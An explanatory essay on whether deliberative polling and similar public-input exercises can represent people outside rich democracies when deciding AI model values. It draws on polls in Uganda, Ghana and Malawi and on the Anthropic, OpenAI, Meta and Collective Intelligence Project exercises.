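# Can public deliberation about AI values be representative outside rich democracies?

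## Public deliberation as a way to decide what AI models should value

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public twice, before and after its members read or watch balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, an outline from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Some AI developers have adopted similar ideas for value elicitation, which means asking people what an AI model should do or prioritise so that their answers can shape its rules or training. For the answers to represent people outside rich democracies too, the method must also work in places where many people have had little schooling and governments keep poor lists of residents.

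### Why a developer would ask the public, and why a survey may not be enough

Someone has to decide how a chatbot should respond to requests for political argument, sexual content or a verdict on a conspiracy theory. Developers increasingly write these decisions down in ordinary language. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. People can have views on such rules without knowing how training works. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) sets out a method for turning public input into a "constitution" of plain-language principles and training a model to follow it.

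In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI justifies seeking public input by arguing that no one person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. A model's defaults are powerful because they govern every conversation in which the user has not changed them, and the company hopes that public input will make its choices more legitimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that public feedback helps keep humanity in control of AI behaviour. These are reasons to consult people outside the company, but they do not settle whom to consult or how.

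The cheapest way to consult the public is an ordinary survey, but people may not have stable opinions for it to measure. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was quite low, which suggested that many respondents had no stable view and had produced an answer on the spot. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the finding to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may construct a preference while they rate, or answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Even well-informed people may lack a stable opinion on a question they have never considered. According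 to the paper, raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. The doubt is greatest for contested questions of value, which a developer has most reason to put to the public.

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, make the same complaint about opinion polls in general, that the typical respondent has barely thought about the question before the interviewer asks it. This may be because a single citizen has little reason to study an issue, which social scientists call rational ignorance. Some political scientists reply that deliberation is unnecessary, because people use simple cues to get close to the opinion they would hold if they were better informed. That reply is probably weaker for AI than for elections, since few people can look to a familiar party or group for its position on how a chatbot should behave.

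OpenAI's own exercise had a related limit. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt, so they judged each behaviour in isolation. They could favour allowing erotica, for instance, without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI concluded that it needs methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

### How a deliberative poll works, step by step

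A good example is a poll in Nsanje, the poorest district of Malawi, where floods recur and the government wants the people of one low-lying area to move. *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management* (2022) describes how researchers first drew up 32 policy options with a local advisory group of 28 people, including officials, community leaders and charity representatives.

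The researchers then drew a random sample. They chose two areas because they had experienced flooding, and randomly selected villages within them, then households, then one adult from each household. Random selection separates the method from most other public consultation. *Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019), a study of Ghana's first deliberative poll, argues that town meetings attract people who feel strongly enough to attend, focus groups are too small to be statistically representative, and organisations that claim to speak for the public can have views and interests of their own.

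Two weeks before the event, interviewers surveyed 480 people, who rated each option from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important). This baseline survey took place before any briefing or discussion, so its results should be roughly what an ordinary poll would have found. Researchers can also compare later answers with it.

On arrival, the participants watched a 15-minute briefing video in Chichewa, the local language, and received a written version. The briefing covered arguments for and against every option. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to 24 groups of about 20, which met over two days. Random assignment matters because people otherwise tend to discuss public affairs with others like themselves. Each group had a moderator to run the discussion, a role that software fills in some online forums. Fishkin and Luskin expect the moderator to keep the talk civil,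 draw out the shy, restrain the talkative and make sure the group hears all the major arguments in the briefing. Moderators in these polls are also trained to keep their opinions to themselves.

Each group drew up questions for a panel of experts, who answered them in front of all the participants. The answers usually concern costs, consequences and trade-offs rather than simple facts, which is why Fishkin and Luskin want panels with a balance of perspectives. The Nsanje panel consisted of a district disaster officer, a clinical officer, a manager from a local charity and an agricultural officer from a government ministry. They knew the district well, but at least two worked for the authorities, who had already taken a side on relocation.

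Finally, participants answered the baseline questions again, in confidence. In Nsanje, research assistants interviewed only people whose groups they had not moderated. These second answers are the participants' considered opinions. The group does not have to agree on a verdict, as a jury does, and a participant who disagrees with everyone else can say so privately.

Many deliberative polls add a control group of people who take both surveys but do not deliberate, so that researchers can rule out other causes of change. The Ghanaian poll had no control group. Chirawurah and colleagues think outside events are unlikely to have changed opinion on such specific proposals. That is reasonable, but a second interview can itself change people's answers, and a control group would have shown by how much. Even with a control group, researchers measure the effect of the whole process, not of the moderated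 discussions alone. Participants may start reading and talking about the subject as soon as they accept the invitation, weeks before they meet a moderator.

### The inference and how to test it

The method rests on the inference that if a sample resembles the population and deliberates under good conditions, its considered opinions show what the whole population would think under similarly good conditions. Chirawurah and colleagues see this hypothetical step as both the method's merit and its vulnerability. The result does not describe what people think now or predict how they would vote next month, since most of the population will not have seen the briefing or heard the experts.

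Nobody can check the conclusion directly, because that would mean briefing an entire district and giving everyone in it two days to talk. Researchers can only check the premises, and one of them includes a judgement about what "good conditions" are. Fishkin and Luskin define these in five parts: arguments should rest on reasonably accurate facts; arguments should be answered with contrary arguments; participants should talk and listen with respect; they should judge an argument on its merits and not by who makes it; and every view held by a significant part of the population should get attention. The definition sets no standard of eloquence or schooling. Someone who thinks a poll failed to meet one of these conditions can reject its conclusion while accepting that its numerical results are accurate.

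Chirawurah and colleagues turned these premises into nine criteria for the success of the poll in Tamale, a city in northern Ghana. Eight of them cover whether the sample is representative, whether the discussion is fair, and whether the final opinions are informed and the participants' own.

A representative sample has to match the population in demographics and attitudes, and it has to be large enough. If poor people or opponents of a policy are missing, their presence might have changed the discussion. Researchers usually test for a match by comparing the people who deliberated with those who took the baseline survey but didn't attend. This helps detect bias from attrition, the loss of selected people after the baseline survey. It cannot detect coverage error, which arises when part of the population could never have been selected, because those people are missing from both groups. The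 Nsanje researchers aimed for a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence and calculated that they needed about 190 people in each of their two areas. By the same calculation, a random jury of twelve has a margin of about 28 points, which is too wide to infer much about a population.

Two more of the criteria concern fairness. Participants need a real opportunity to engage with evidence and with arguments for and against each proposal, and the more advantaged must not dominate. Domination here means that a group's average opinion moves towards the starting opinion of its more advantaged members, such as men or the better educated. Researchers look for it by counting how often groups move in that direction. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017), a study of two polls in Uganda, also tests for polarisation, in which a group's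 average opinion moves further from the midpoint on the side where it began. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces polarisation to a lopsided supply of arguments in groups that already lean one way, and to social pressure to join the apparent majority. Organisers use balanced briefings to counter the lopsided arguments and confidential surveys to counter the social pressure.

The remaining three criteria concern the opinions themselves. Knowledge questions in both surveys show whether participants learned anything. Confidential individual answers let researchers measure how each person's opinions changed, which a group verdict would hide. The conclusions should also have identifiable reasons, which researchers look for in discussion transcripts and in statistical links between participants' values and their policy ratings.

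Of these, opinion change is the easiest to misread. Chirawurah and colleagues do not treat it as a success in itself, since a person can hear every objection and keep the same view with better reasons for it. Converse found that people without a real opinion change their answers even without deliberation. Fishkin and Luskin accept that some individual changes may be random in this way, and they put more weight on net change across the sample. Random guesses tend to cancel out over a few hundred people, so a net shift shows that something moved them, but it could have been a good argument, a slanted briefing or a persuasive moderator. The evidence on opinion change is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the deliberation was fair.

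The remaining criterion is that the poll should take place where someone is likely to act on the results. This concerns what governments and companies do afterwards, so a poll could fail it completely and still describe informed public opinion well.

Sceptics doubt that people with little education can deliberate in this way. The political theorist Russell Hardin called deliberative democracy "the democracy of elite intellectuals" in 1999 and thought that it would work, if at all, in parlours and academic conferences. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young worried that advantaged people tend to control a discussion and impose their views on the others. The two objections reinforce each other in a poor district, where a farmer who cannot read the briefing has less independent access to the facts and so more reason to defer to a neighbour who can. Fishkin and colleagues themselves acknowledge this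 danger. But schooling does not seem to guarantee good deliberation. Shawn Rosenberg concluded from a case study in California that even highly educated adults very rarely deliberated in the rational and reflective way that the theory assumes. If that is right, the quality of the procedure may matter more than the participants' schooling. The organisers in Uganda and Ghana relied on the procedure, using video briefings and replacing written questionnaires with interviews.

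### Where organisers have tried it

The table lists the main face-to-face polls that bear on the dispute.

| Place | Date | Subject | Deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa, Uganda | July 2014 | Resettlement after disasters, land management, population pressure | 201 |
| Butaleja, Uganda | July 2014 | Resettlement after disasters, land management, population pressure | 217 |
| Tamale, Ghana | January 2015 | Water, sanitation, hygiene and food security | 208 |
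| Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia | December 2015 | Large infrastructure projects | 317 |
| Mongolia (national) | April 2017 | Constitutional amendments | 669 |
| Nsanje, Malawi | June 2017 | Flood risk policy | 468 |
| Mongolia (national) | February 2023 | Rights, parliament, the economy and social problems | About 800 |

The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® in the Bududa and Butaleja Districts of Uganda* describes the Ugandan polls as the first in Africa. Mongolia held a poll in its capital before holding national ones. Residents of the capital considered 14 projects that the city would have had to borrow for, according to the lab's *Mongolia's First Deliberative Poll*. The figure for the 2017 national poll comes from a more critical source, ConstitutionNet's *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*. The lab's own counts for 2023 differ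 slightly, with "over 800" in *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll* and "nearly 800" in *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin is an author of both the Ugandan and the Ghanaian studies and holds the trademark on the name "Deliberative Polling". Fees from the trademark support research at the Stanford centre. Researchers in South Africa and Malawi conducted the Malawian study, though Stanford experts guided the training of their assistants. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to look harder at how each team measured success.

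None of the seven polls was about AI, either. They test whether the procedure works with participants who have little schooling, or across a large and thinly populated country. Success there would answer Hardin, but it would not show that the same people could form considered opinions about a chatbot in a weekend. The farmers of Nsanje had lived with floods for years before anyone asked them about flood policy, and many participants in a forum on AI will have much less experience of the subject.

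Another complaint is that the method comes from outside. The publisher's summary of the book *Deliberative Democracy in Asia* describes deliberative polling as "parachuted" into the region without regard to older traditions of public discussion. Chirawurah and colleagues are more hopeful about such traditions in Ghana, where chiefs meet the public at gatherings called durbars. They see the durbar as a starting point for citizen discussion of policy, although its form varies widely from place to place.

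India has a strong tradition of public deliberation but does not appear in the table. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Asia* page lists no Indian projects, and the chapters on deliberative polling in *Deliberative democracy in Asia* cover Japan, South Korea, Macao and Mongolia. The Indian evidence comes from online forums on AI and from gram sabhas, the village assemblies that Parthasarathy and Rao, in *Deliberative Democracy in India*, identify as the country's present form of state-sponsored deliberation. Gram sabhas are open meetings that discuss village budgets, roads and drains, and who should benefit from public programmes. They do not use random samples or survey participants before and after. Researchers can learn from them who speaks and who gets a reply, but not what the whole village would think after a balanced briefing.

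## How public input has reached AI models, and from which countries

In 2023 about 1,000 Americans helped to write the principles for an experimental version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation that seeks to give the public a say in AI. The announcement, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, presents it as one of several methods the organisation was testing under the name Alignment Assemblies. Anthropic has long since replaced the models involved, but the experiment is still worth studying because the researchers documented each step from the public's written suggestions to the changes in a model's behaviour.

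### From a typed sentence to a trained model

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers accepted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, so the researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much. It still caused coverage error, because it excluded people who had never come across the technology. The same filter would probably exclude most adults in a district like Nsanje. For communities with little experience of AI, the researchers recommend more education about what the systems can do and more time for deliberation.

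Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an open-source website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers started the list with 21 examples, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. In earlier trials without examples, people were confused and proposed things that a chatbot's rules could not cover. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense.

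Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and any statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. Some of these decisions depended on what a chatbot could do at the time. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. Some AI agents can now act online, so whether they should report illegal activity has become one of the harder questions about them.

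To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants into groups by how they had voted, and found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score for a statement is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

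If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), just below the cut-off of 0.723. Because neither share can exceed 1, a statement could pass only if at least 72 percent of each group agreed with it. If 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agreed, about three-quarters of all participants would be in favour, but the statement would score 0.38 and fail.

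*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because under the scoring system a large minority that votes together on many issues can block a statement. A small minority scattered across the two groups has little protection. If 5 percent of each group rejected a statement and everyone else accepted it, the statement would score about 0.90 and pass easily. This would matter more in an exercise that pooled several countries, because a small national sample might never form its own group.

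The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, so that the two constitutions would be similar enough to train and compare. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They gave every principle the same weight and did not ask participants what should happen when two principles conflict.

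Participants largely agreed with each other. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. The researchers take this as a sign that public input could overcome partisan divides. The agreement may equally reflect how general the statements were, since few people would object, for example, to a chatbot being respectful. The researchers also warn that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

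The researchers used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had already developed, to train a model on the public's principles. In this method, a model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. These choices replace human raters' comparisons as the training signal in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, which they called the standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the prompts and the number of training steps, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the principles.

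About half of the ideas appeared in both the public and the standard constitution. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, easily understood answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. Compared with the standard constitution, its principles more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. This difference was only just statistically significant, although the paper's summary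 describes the models as equivalent.

The researchers gave both models questions about politics from US opinion surveys and compared their answers with Americans' answers. The public model matched Americans slightly less well than the standard model, by 2 to 3 percentage points in every political group. The researchers think this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, which led the model to decline more often to give an opinion. People may therefore want a model that does not share their views, and a developer who judged representativeness by how closely a model's answers match the public's would miss this.

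The public model was sometimes less evasive than the standard model. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the researchers wrote the prompts for these examples to bring out differences. They had no direct measure of how well the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of constitutions for AI, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The raters also came from a separate pool of paid workers, so their ratings don't show whether the people who wrote the principles liked the result.

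These participants voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them, although Anthropic describes Polis as a platform for "online deliberative processes". The researchers suggest that discussion could produce a more reflective public voice.

At least one idea from the exercise reached a commercial product. Anthropic reported in the Claude 3 model card, from March 2024, that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. Claude's constitution has since become a different kind of document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says it emphasizes character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. One-line statements fit easily into a list of principles, but it is much less clear how a public vote would revise a description of a character, so Anthropic could probably not repeat the 2023 method unchanged.

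### OpenAI's route through the Model Spec

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. By February 2025 it was running its own studies, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilots in which around 1,000 people reviewed how models behaved. It said then that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future versions of the Spec.

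The collective alignment exercise followed in August 2025. Participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, then ranked the model's possible responses and explained the ranking. They could write their explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English. In countries like India and Kenya, that requirement favours people with more schooling.

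OpenAI had to infer what rules would explain the participants' rankings. The company first had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because the model had earlier been trained partly on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the text of the Spec.

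OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether that wording brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example, that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more people.

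OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers also weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI was less likely to adopt proposals about rules high in the Spec's hierarchy, where users and developers cannot override the company. It did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

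Anthropic's exercise and OpenAI's had opposite weaknesses. The Americans who took part in Anthropic's exercise on Polis wrote the rules, and the researchers changed their wording very little, but the participants did not see how a model would behave under those rules. OpenAI's participants saw specific behaviour and could say what was wrong with it, but somebody else wrote the rule. Neither group heard opposing arguments from experts or fellow participants before answering.

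OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026, organising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that models need to exercise good judgement where their instructions run out. There is no clear evidence that a public exercise shaped the revision. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), refers to learning from research, real-world use and feedback, but neither it nor Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) mentions a survey or forum. Public input could still have influenced the revision indirectly. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice, so changes that OpenAI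 made after the 2025 exercise may well survive in it.

According to Constantin, OpenAI is now asking the public where they disagree with the balance that the new Spec strikes. An open invitation attracts people who already know about the document and care enough to respond, the same problem that Chirawurah and colleagues see in town meetings. OpenAI also makes the decision internally. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company says that many past changes came from public feedback, but that includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised exercises.

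### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run its own international surveys, called Global Dialogues. In the sixth round, in 2025, the project asked more than 1,000 people about AI agents, which can make bookings, transfer money or negotiate on a user's behalf. About eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes situations, even if that makes it slower. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps.

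The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives some results by region. In Asia, about a third of participants generally trusted AI companies, and trust in government was lower. Europeans tended to trust government more than AI companies. Participants in Africa and the Middle East trusted AI moderately and strongly wanted human oversight. These regional results can hide large differences between countries, since "Africa and the Middle East" includes both Saudi Arabia and Malawi.

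The organisation does not list the countries in this write-up or explain how it found the participants. They seem to have been unusually familiar with AI. Even among rural participants, 38 percent used it every day, which seems too high for rural people in general, especially in poor countries. The write-up describes no briefing or group discussion, so the round is best read as a survey of current opinion among people who already use AI.

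Unlike the other exercises, the Global Dialogues could reach AI models through a set of tests. The Collective Intelligence Project is building these tests to check whether agents act in line with the preferences people express in the surveys. A developer could use them without changing its constitution or rulebook. But if the preferences came mainly from frequent users, an agent could pass the tests and still behave in ways that most people in a country would reject.

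The organisation also designed the sixth round together with the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll on AI agents that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened in November 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle and PayPal as partners. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies with the strongest models.

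### Which countries the participants came from

Most deliberation about AI in company exercises has taken place in forums that Meta commissioned or joined. Meta's Community Forums are deliberative polls on its products, and it runs most of these polls with the Stanford lab. Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, argues for the forums in *Let the Public Govern AI*, saying that without them a small group inside each company writes the rules, and the public learns of the rules only when journalists expose a failure.

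The table sets the forums beside the other exercises. Income levels follow the World Bank's classification of July 2025.

| Exercise | Date | Countries and income level | Sample | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 | United States (high) | 1,002 | Proposed statements and voted |
| Meta's forum on generative AI | October 2023 | Germany, Spain, United States (high); Brazil (upper-middle) | 1,545 | Deliberated |
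| Meta's second forum on generative AI | October 2024 | Saudi Arabia (high); South Africa, Turkey (upper-middle); India, Nigeria (lower-middle) | 887 | Deliberated |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | August 2025 (published) | 19 countries, mostly high-income, with some middle-income | About 1,000 | Ranked responses and explained why |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | 2025 | Several world regions | Over 1,000 | Answered a survey |
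| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents | November 2025 | United States (high); India (lower-middle) | 503 | Deliberated |

The figures for the forums come from Meta. Its numbers for the first two add up to 2,432 people from nine countries, but Siu counts 1,500 people from six.

In 2023, four of the five national samples in these exercises came from high-income countries, and the fifth came from Brazil. In the forums of 2024 and 2025, five of the seven national samples came from middle-income countries. The change was partly a return to an earlier approach, because Meta's first pilot, a 2022 forum on climate misinformation, had included India and Nigeria.

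The input looks less representative when one counts people instead of countries. Meta's summary does not break the samples down by country. If each forum divided its sample evenly among its countries, about two-thirds of the 3,937 people in Anthropic's exercise and the three forums on AI lived in high-income countries, compared with about a sixth of the world's population.

A country can also be included with too few participants to show what its people think. Meta's 2024 forum had 887 participants, an average of 177 per country. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is what the researchers in Nsanje aimed for. A third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 each. Even if OpenAI had chosen them at random, the margin for a country with 37 participants would be around 16 points.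 Kenya was one of those 18 countries, so the sample provides very little evidence of what Kenyans want from a chatbot.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises had the clearest route into a model's written rules, but they involved no deliberation. Participants who did deliberate advised on products and policies, and company teams decide what to do with that advice. So no exercise in the table combines deliberation in a middle-income country with a documented path from the participants' conclusions to a model's training.

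Meta says it invests in the forums because its products should represent the people who use them, which helps explain which countries it picks. Siu likewise expects the Industry-Wide Forum to tell companies what users want. This aim is a good reason to include India, where Meta has a very large number of users. It gives companies much less reason to include countries where few people are online, although an AI system can affect people there who never use it, for example when an official or employer relies on one.

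Low-income countries are almost entirely missing. None of the countries Meta lists for its forums on AI is low-income. OpenAI's appendix lists 42 places, including Malawi and Syria, which are low-income, but the participants lived in only 19 countries, so the list almost certainly shows where some of them came from. A Malawian living in London may bring a valuable perspective but cannot replace a random sample of Malawians. The Global Dialogues may have reached people in low-income countries, but results by region cannot show whether they did.

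The face-to-face polls in Uganda and Malawi, both low-income countries, were about subjects other than AI. The exercises on AI were held in richer places and recruited people who were mostly easier to reach. Any claim that the method would work for AI in a place like Nsanje therefore has to combine evidence from two different populations.

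## Recruiting a sample without complete registers or internet access

Organisers need a list of people from which to draw a random sample. In rich countries they can usually start with a voter list, a census or a set of telephone numbers. Fishkin and colleagues report that in rural Uganda such data were flawed and mobile coverage was unreliable, so the organisers made their own lists, house by house. The forums on AI met online, so their organisers did not have to travel, but people without a good connection could not take part. Either approach can miss part of the population, even if the response rate is high.

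### From a list of households to one adult

The Ugandan and Ghanaian teams, like the one in Nsanje, picked households at random, then picked one adult at random from each, and an interviewer surveyed that person at home. Choosing the adult at random matters because an interviewer who questions whoever is in will survey too many people who spend their days at home. The teams differed mainly in where they got their lists.

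In Bududa, community scouts listed the households in 21 parishes and the adults who lived in them. To choose the parishes, the organisers sorted the district's sub-counties by landslide risk, selected some from each category, and drew three parishes from each selected sub-county (Neema, Bua and colleagues, 2018, *Community Perspective on Policy Options for Resettlement Management*). Parishes with more people supplied more participants, and nobody over 75 was eligible.

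The first stage is hard to reconstruct because Neema and colleagues report seven sub-counties, but their breakdown by risk adds up to six in one place and eight in another. The organisers automatically included the only low-risk sub-county and took only some of the others, so its residents had a better chance of selection than people on the dangerous slopes. A simple average of the answers would give the low-risk residents slightly too much weight on a question like resettlement.

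In Tamale, the organisers drew a stratified sample by dividing a household roster from the Ghana Statistical Service into groups and selecting from each. Using an official roster takes less work than making a new listing and does not depend on what a scout knows about the neighbours, but a roster goes out of date. Chirawurah and colleagues put the city's growth at 26 percent in a decade and describe its population as constantly changing. A family that had arrived since the last update, or that lived in a building missing from the roster, could not be selected.

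The researchers in Nsanje listed every household in their two study areas, the flood-prone lowland of Nyachikadza and the neighbouring upland of Ndamera. They drew 40 households from each of 12 "group villages", clusters of villages under one chief. After the first interview, each participant received a numbered card, and nobody could join the discussions or take the final survey without one. The researchers did not allow replacements. This rule stops a busy farmer from sending a brother instead and makes it harder for a local leader to fill a vacant place with someone more agreeable.

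### Why nearly everyone came

Most people who gave a first interview went on to take part for two full days. The table shows how many did and who they were. The figures on sex and schooling in Tamale come from *How deliberative designs empower citizens' voices* (Chen, 2020), which cites the poll's appendix.

| Poll | First interviews | Deliberated | Published yield | Men | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
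| Bududa | 210 | 201 | 91% | 58.7% | 10% none, 58% primary only |
| Butaleja | 232 | 217 | 89% | 66% | 8% none, 57% primary only |
| Tamale | 243 | 208 | 85% | 48% | 27.9% never at school, 3.9% with a first degree |
| Nsanje | 480 | 468 | 97.5% | Nearly three-quarters in the lowland | Almost a quarter none, over half primary only |

(Neema and colleagues count 208 participants in Bududa instead of 201, with the same share of men.)

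The four yields are not quite comparable. In Bududa the organisers counted the 11 people who refused the first interview, dividing 201 by 221 to get 91 percent. The figures for Butaleja and Tamale also count refusals. The Malawian figure is 468 divided by the target of 480, which leaves out anyone who refused at the door. The researchers there had also asked people at the first interview to confirm that they could attend. Survey researchers would normally also count people whom interviewers selected but never reached. The published accounts mention only refusals, so the true rates may be somewhat lower in all four cases.

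Even so, the Malawian team lost only 2.5 percent of its sample, after planning for about 20 percent to drop out. By comparison, the Pew Research Center's telephone polls in the United States had a response rate of 6 percent in 2018, even though they took only a few minutes.

Fishkin and colleagues offer three reasons for the high turnout in Uganda. Community leaders and local authorities backed the polls, people cared a lot about the subject, and the organisers paid for transport and gave each participant about seven dollars a day. The payment probably made the sample more representative as well as larger, since the poorest farmers are least able to go without two days' earnings. The leaders' support carries a risk as well as a benefit, because villagers may find it hard to refuse an invitation that the authorities have endorsed, and may then wonder what the authorities want to hear.

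An AI company could easily copy the payment and the transport, but it would have more trouble finding a subject that draws people as strongly. People in Bududa came to talk about landslides, one of which had buried three villages and killed more than 400 people in 2010. A forum on how a chatbot should behave would not be as urgent to them, and local leaders would have less reason to promote it. The company could not safely assume that 90 percent would come.

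To check for bias from attrition, Chirawurah and colleagues compared the 208 participants in Tamale with the 35 people who took the first survey but did not attend, and found very few significant differences in demographics or attitudes. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with only 35 absentees, the two groups would have to differ by about 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be statistically significant. Bududa had just nine absentees, which is too few for a useful comparison but also too few to have changed the result much.

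### People missing from the household lists

Butaleja had a yield of 89 percent, but its sample was two-thirds male. The yield could be high despite this imbalance because it counts only people the organisers had selected, and they could select only people on a list. The interviewers in Uganda chose at random within each household, but from names given by the first person they met there. Fishkin and colleagues mention this in a note, and describe the surplus of men as the one serious distortion in an otherwise excellent sample. Most likely, whoever answered the door, often a man, left out some of the women.

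Chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance. If half of the adults in Butaleja are women, about 19 out of 20 random samples of 217 people would be between about 43 and 57 percent male. The Butaleja sample was 66 percent male. Bududa's sample, at 58.7 percent, was also slightly outside the expected range.

If men and women in Butaleja differed by 20 points on a proposal, having 66 percent men instead of 50 would shift the overall result by about 3 points (0.16 × 20). Researchers can correct this error by weighting, which here means counting each woman's answer about 1.5 times and each man's about 0.75 times. But weighting can't add the arguments that the missing women would have made in the discussions, where a typical group of 14 or 15 people included about five women. Weighting is also accurate only if the women on the lists think like the women who were left off. They may not, since a household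 might well be more likely to name the wife of its head than a daughter-in-law or a widowed aunt.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that women's interests were still well represented, because girls' schooling and family planning ranked high in the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results don't show which priorities would have been on the list, or how strongly people would have supported each one, if half of the participants had been women.

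The imbalance was worse in lowland Nsanje, where only 65 participants, about a quarter of the sample, were women. *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management* suggests that this reflects how families divide their work rather than who answered the door. Many families live partly in both areas, and men seem to do more of the farming on the floodplain while women earn a living elsewhere. If so, the sample may describe fairly well who was in the lowland in mid-2017, but it would still be a poor guide to what the families who depend on that land think about leaving it, because many of the wives were away.

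The lowland sample also exceeded its target by six. According to the researchers, these people "may have requested to participate", and they felt that it would be unethical to turn them away. Random selection is meant to keep out volunteers, but these six could hardly have affected the results. Even if all six had given a proposal 10 out of 10 when everyone else averaged 5, the lowland average would have risen by only about 0.12. The episode is more useful as a warning. It suggests that when a paid event on an urgent subject comes to a small place and most residents are not invited, some of them may ask to join.

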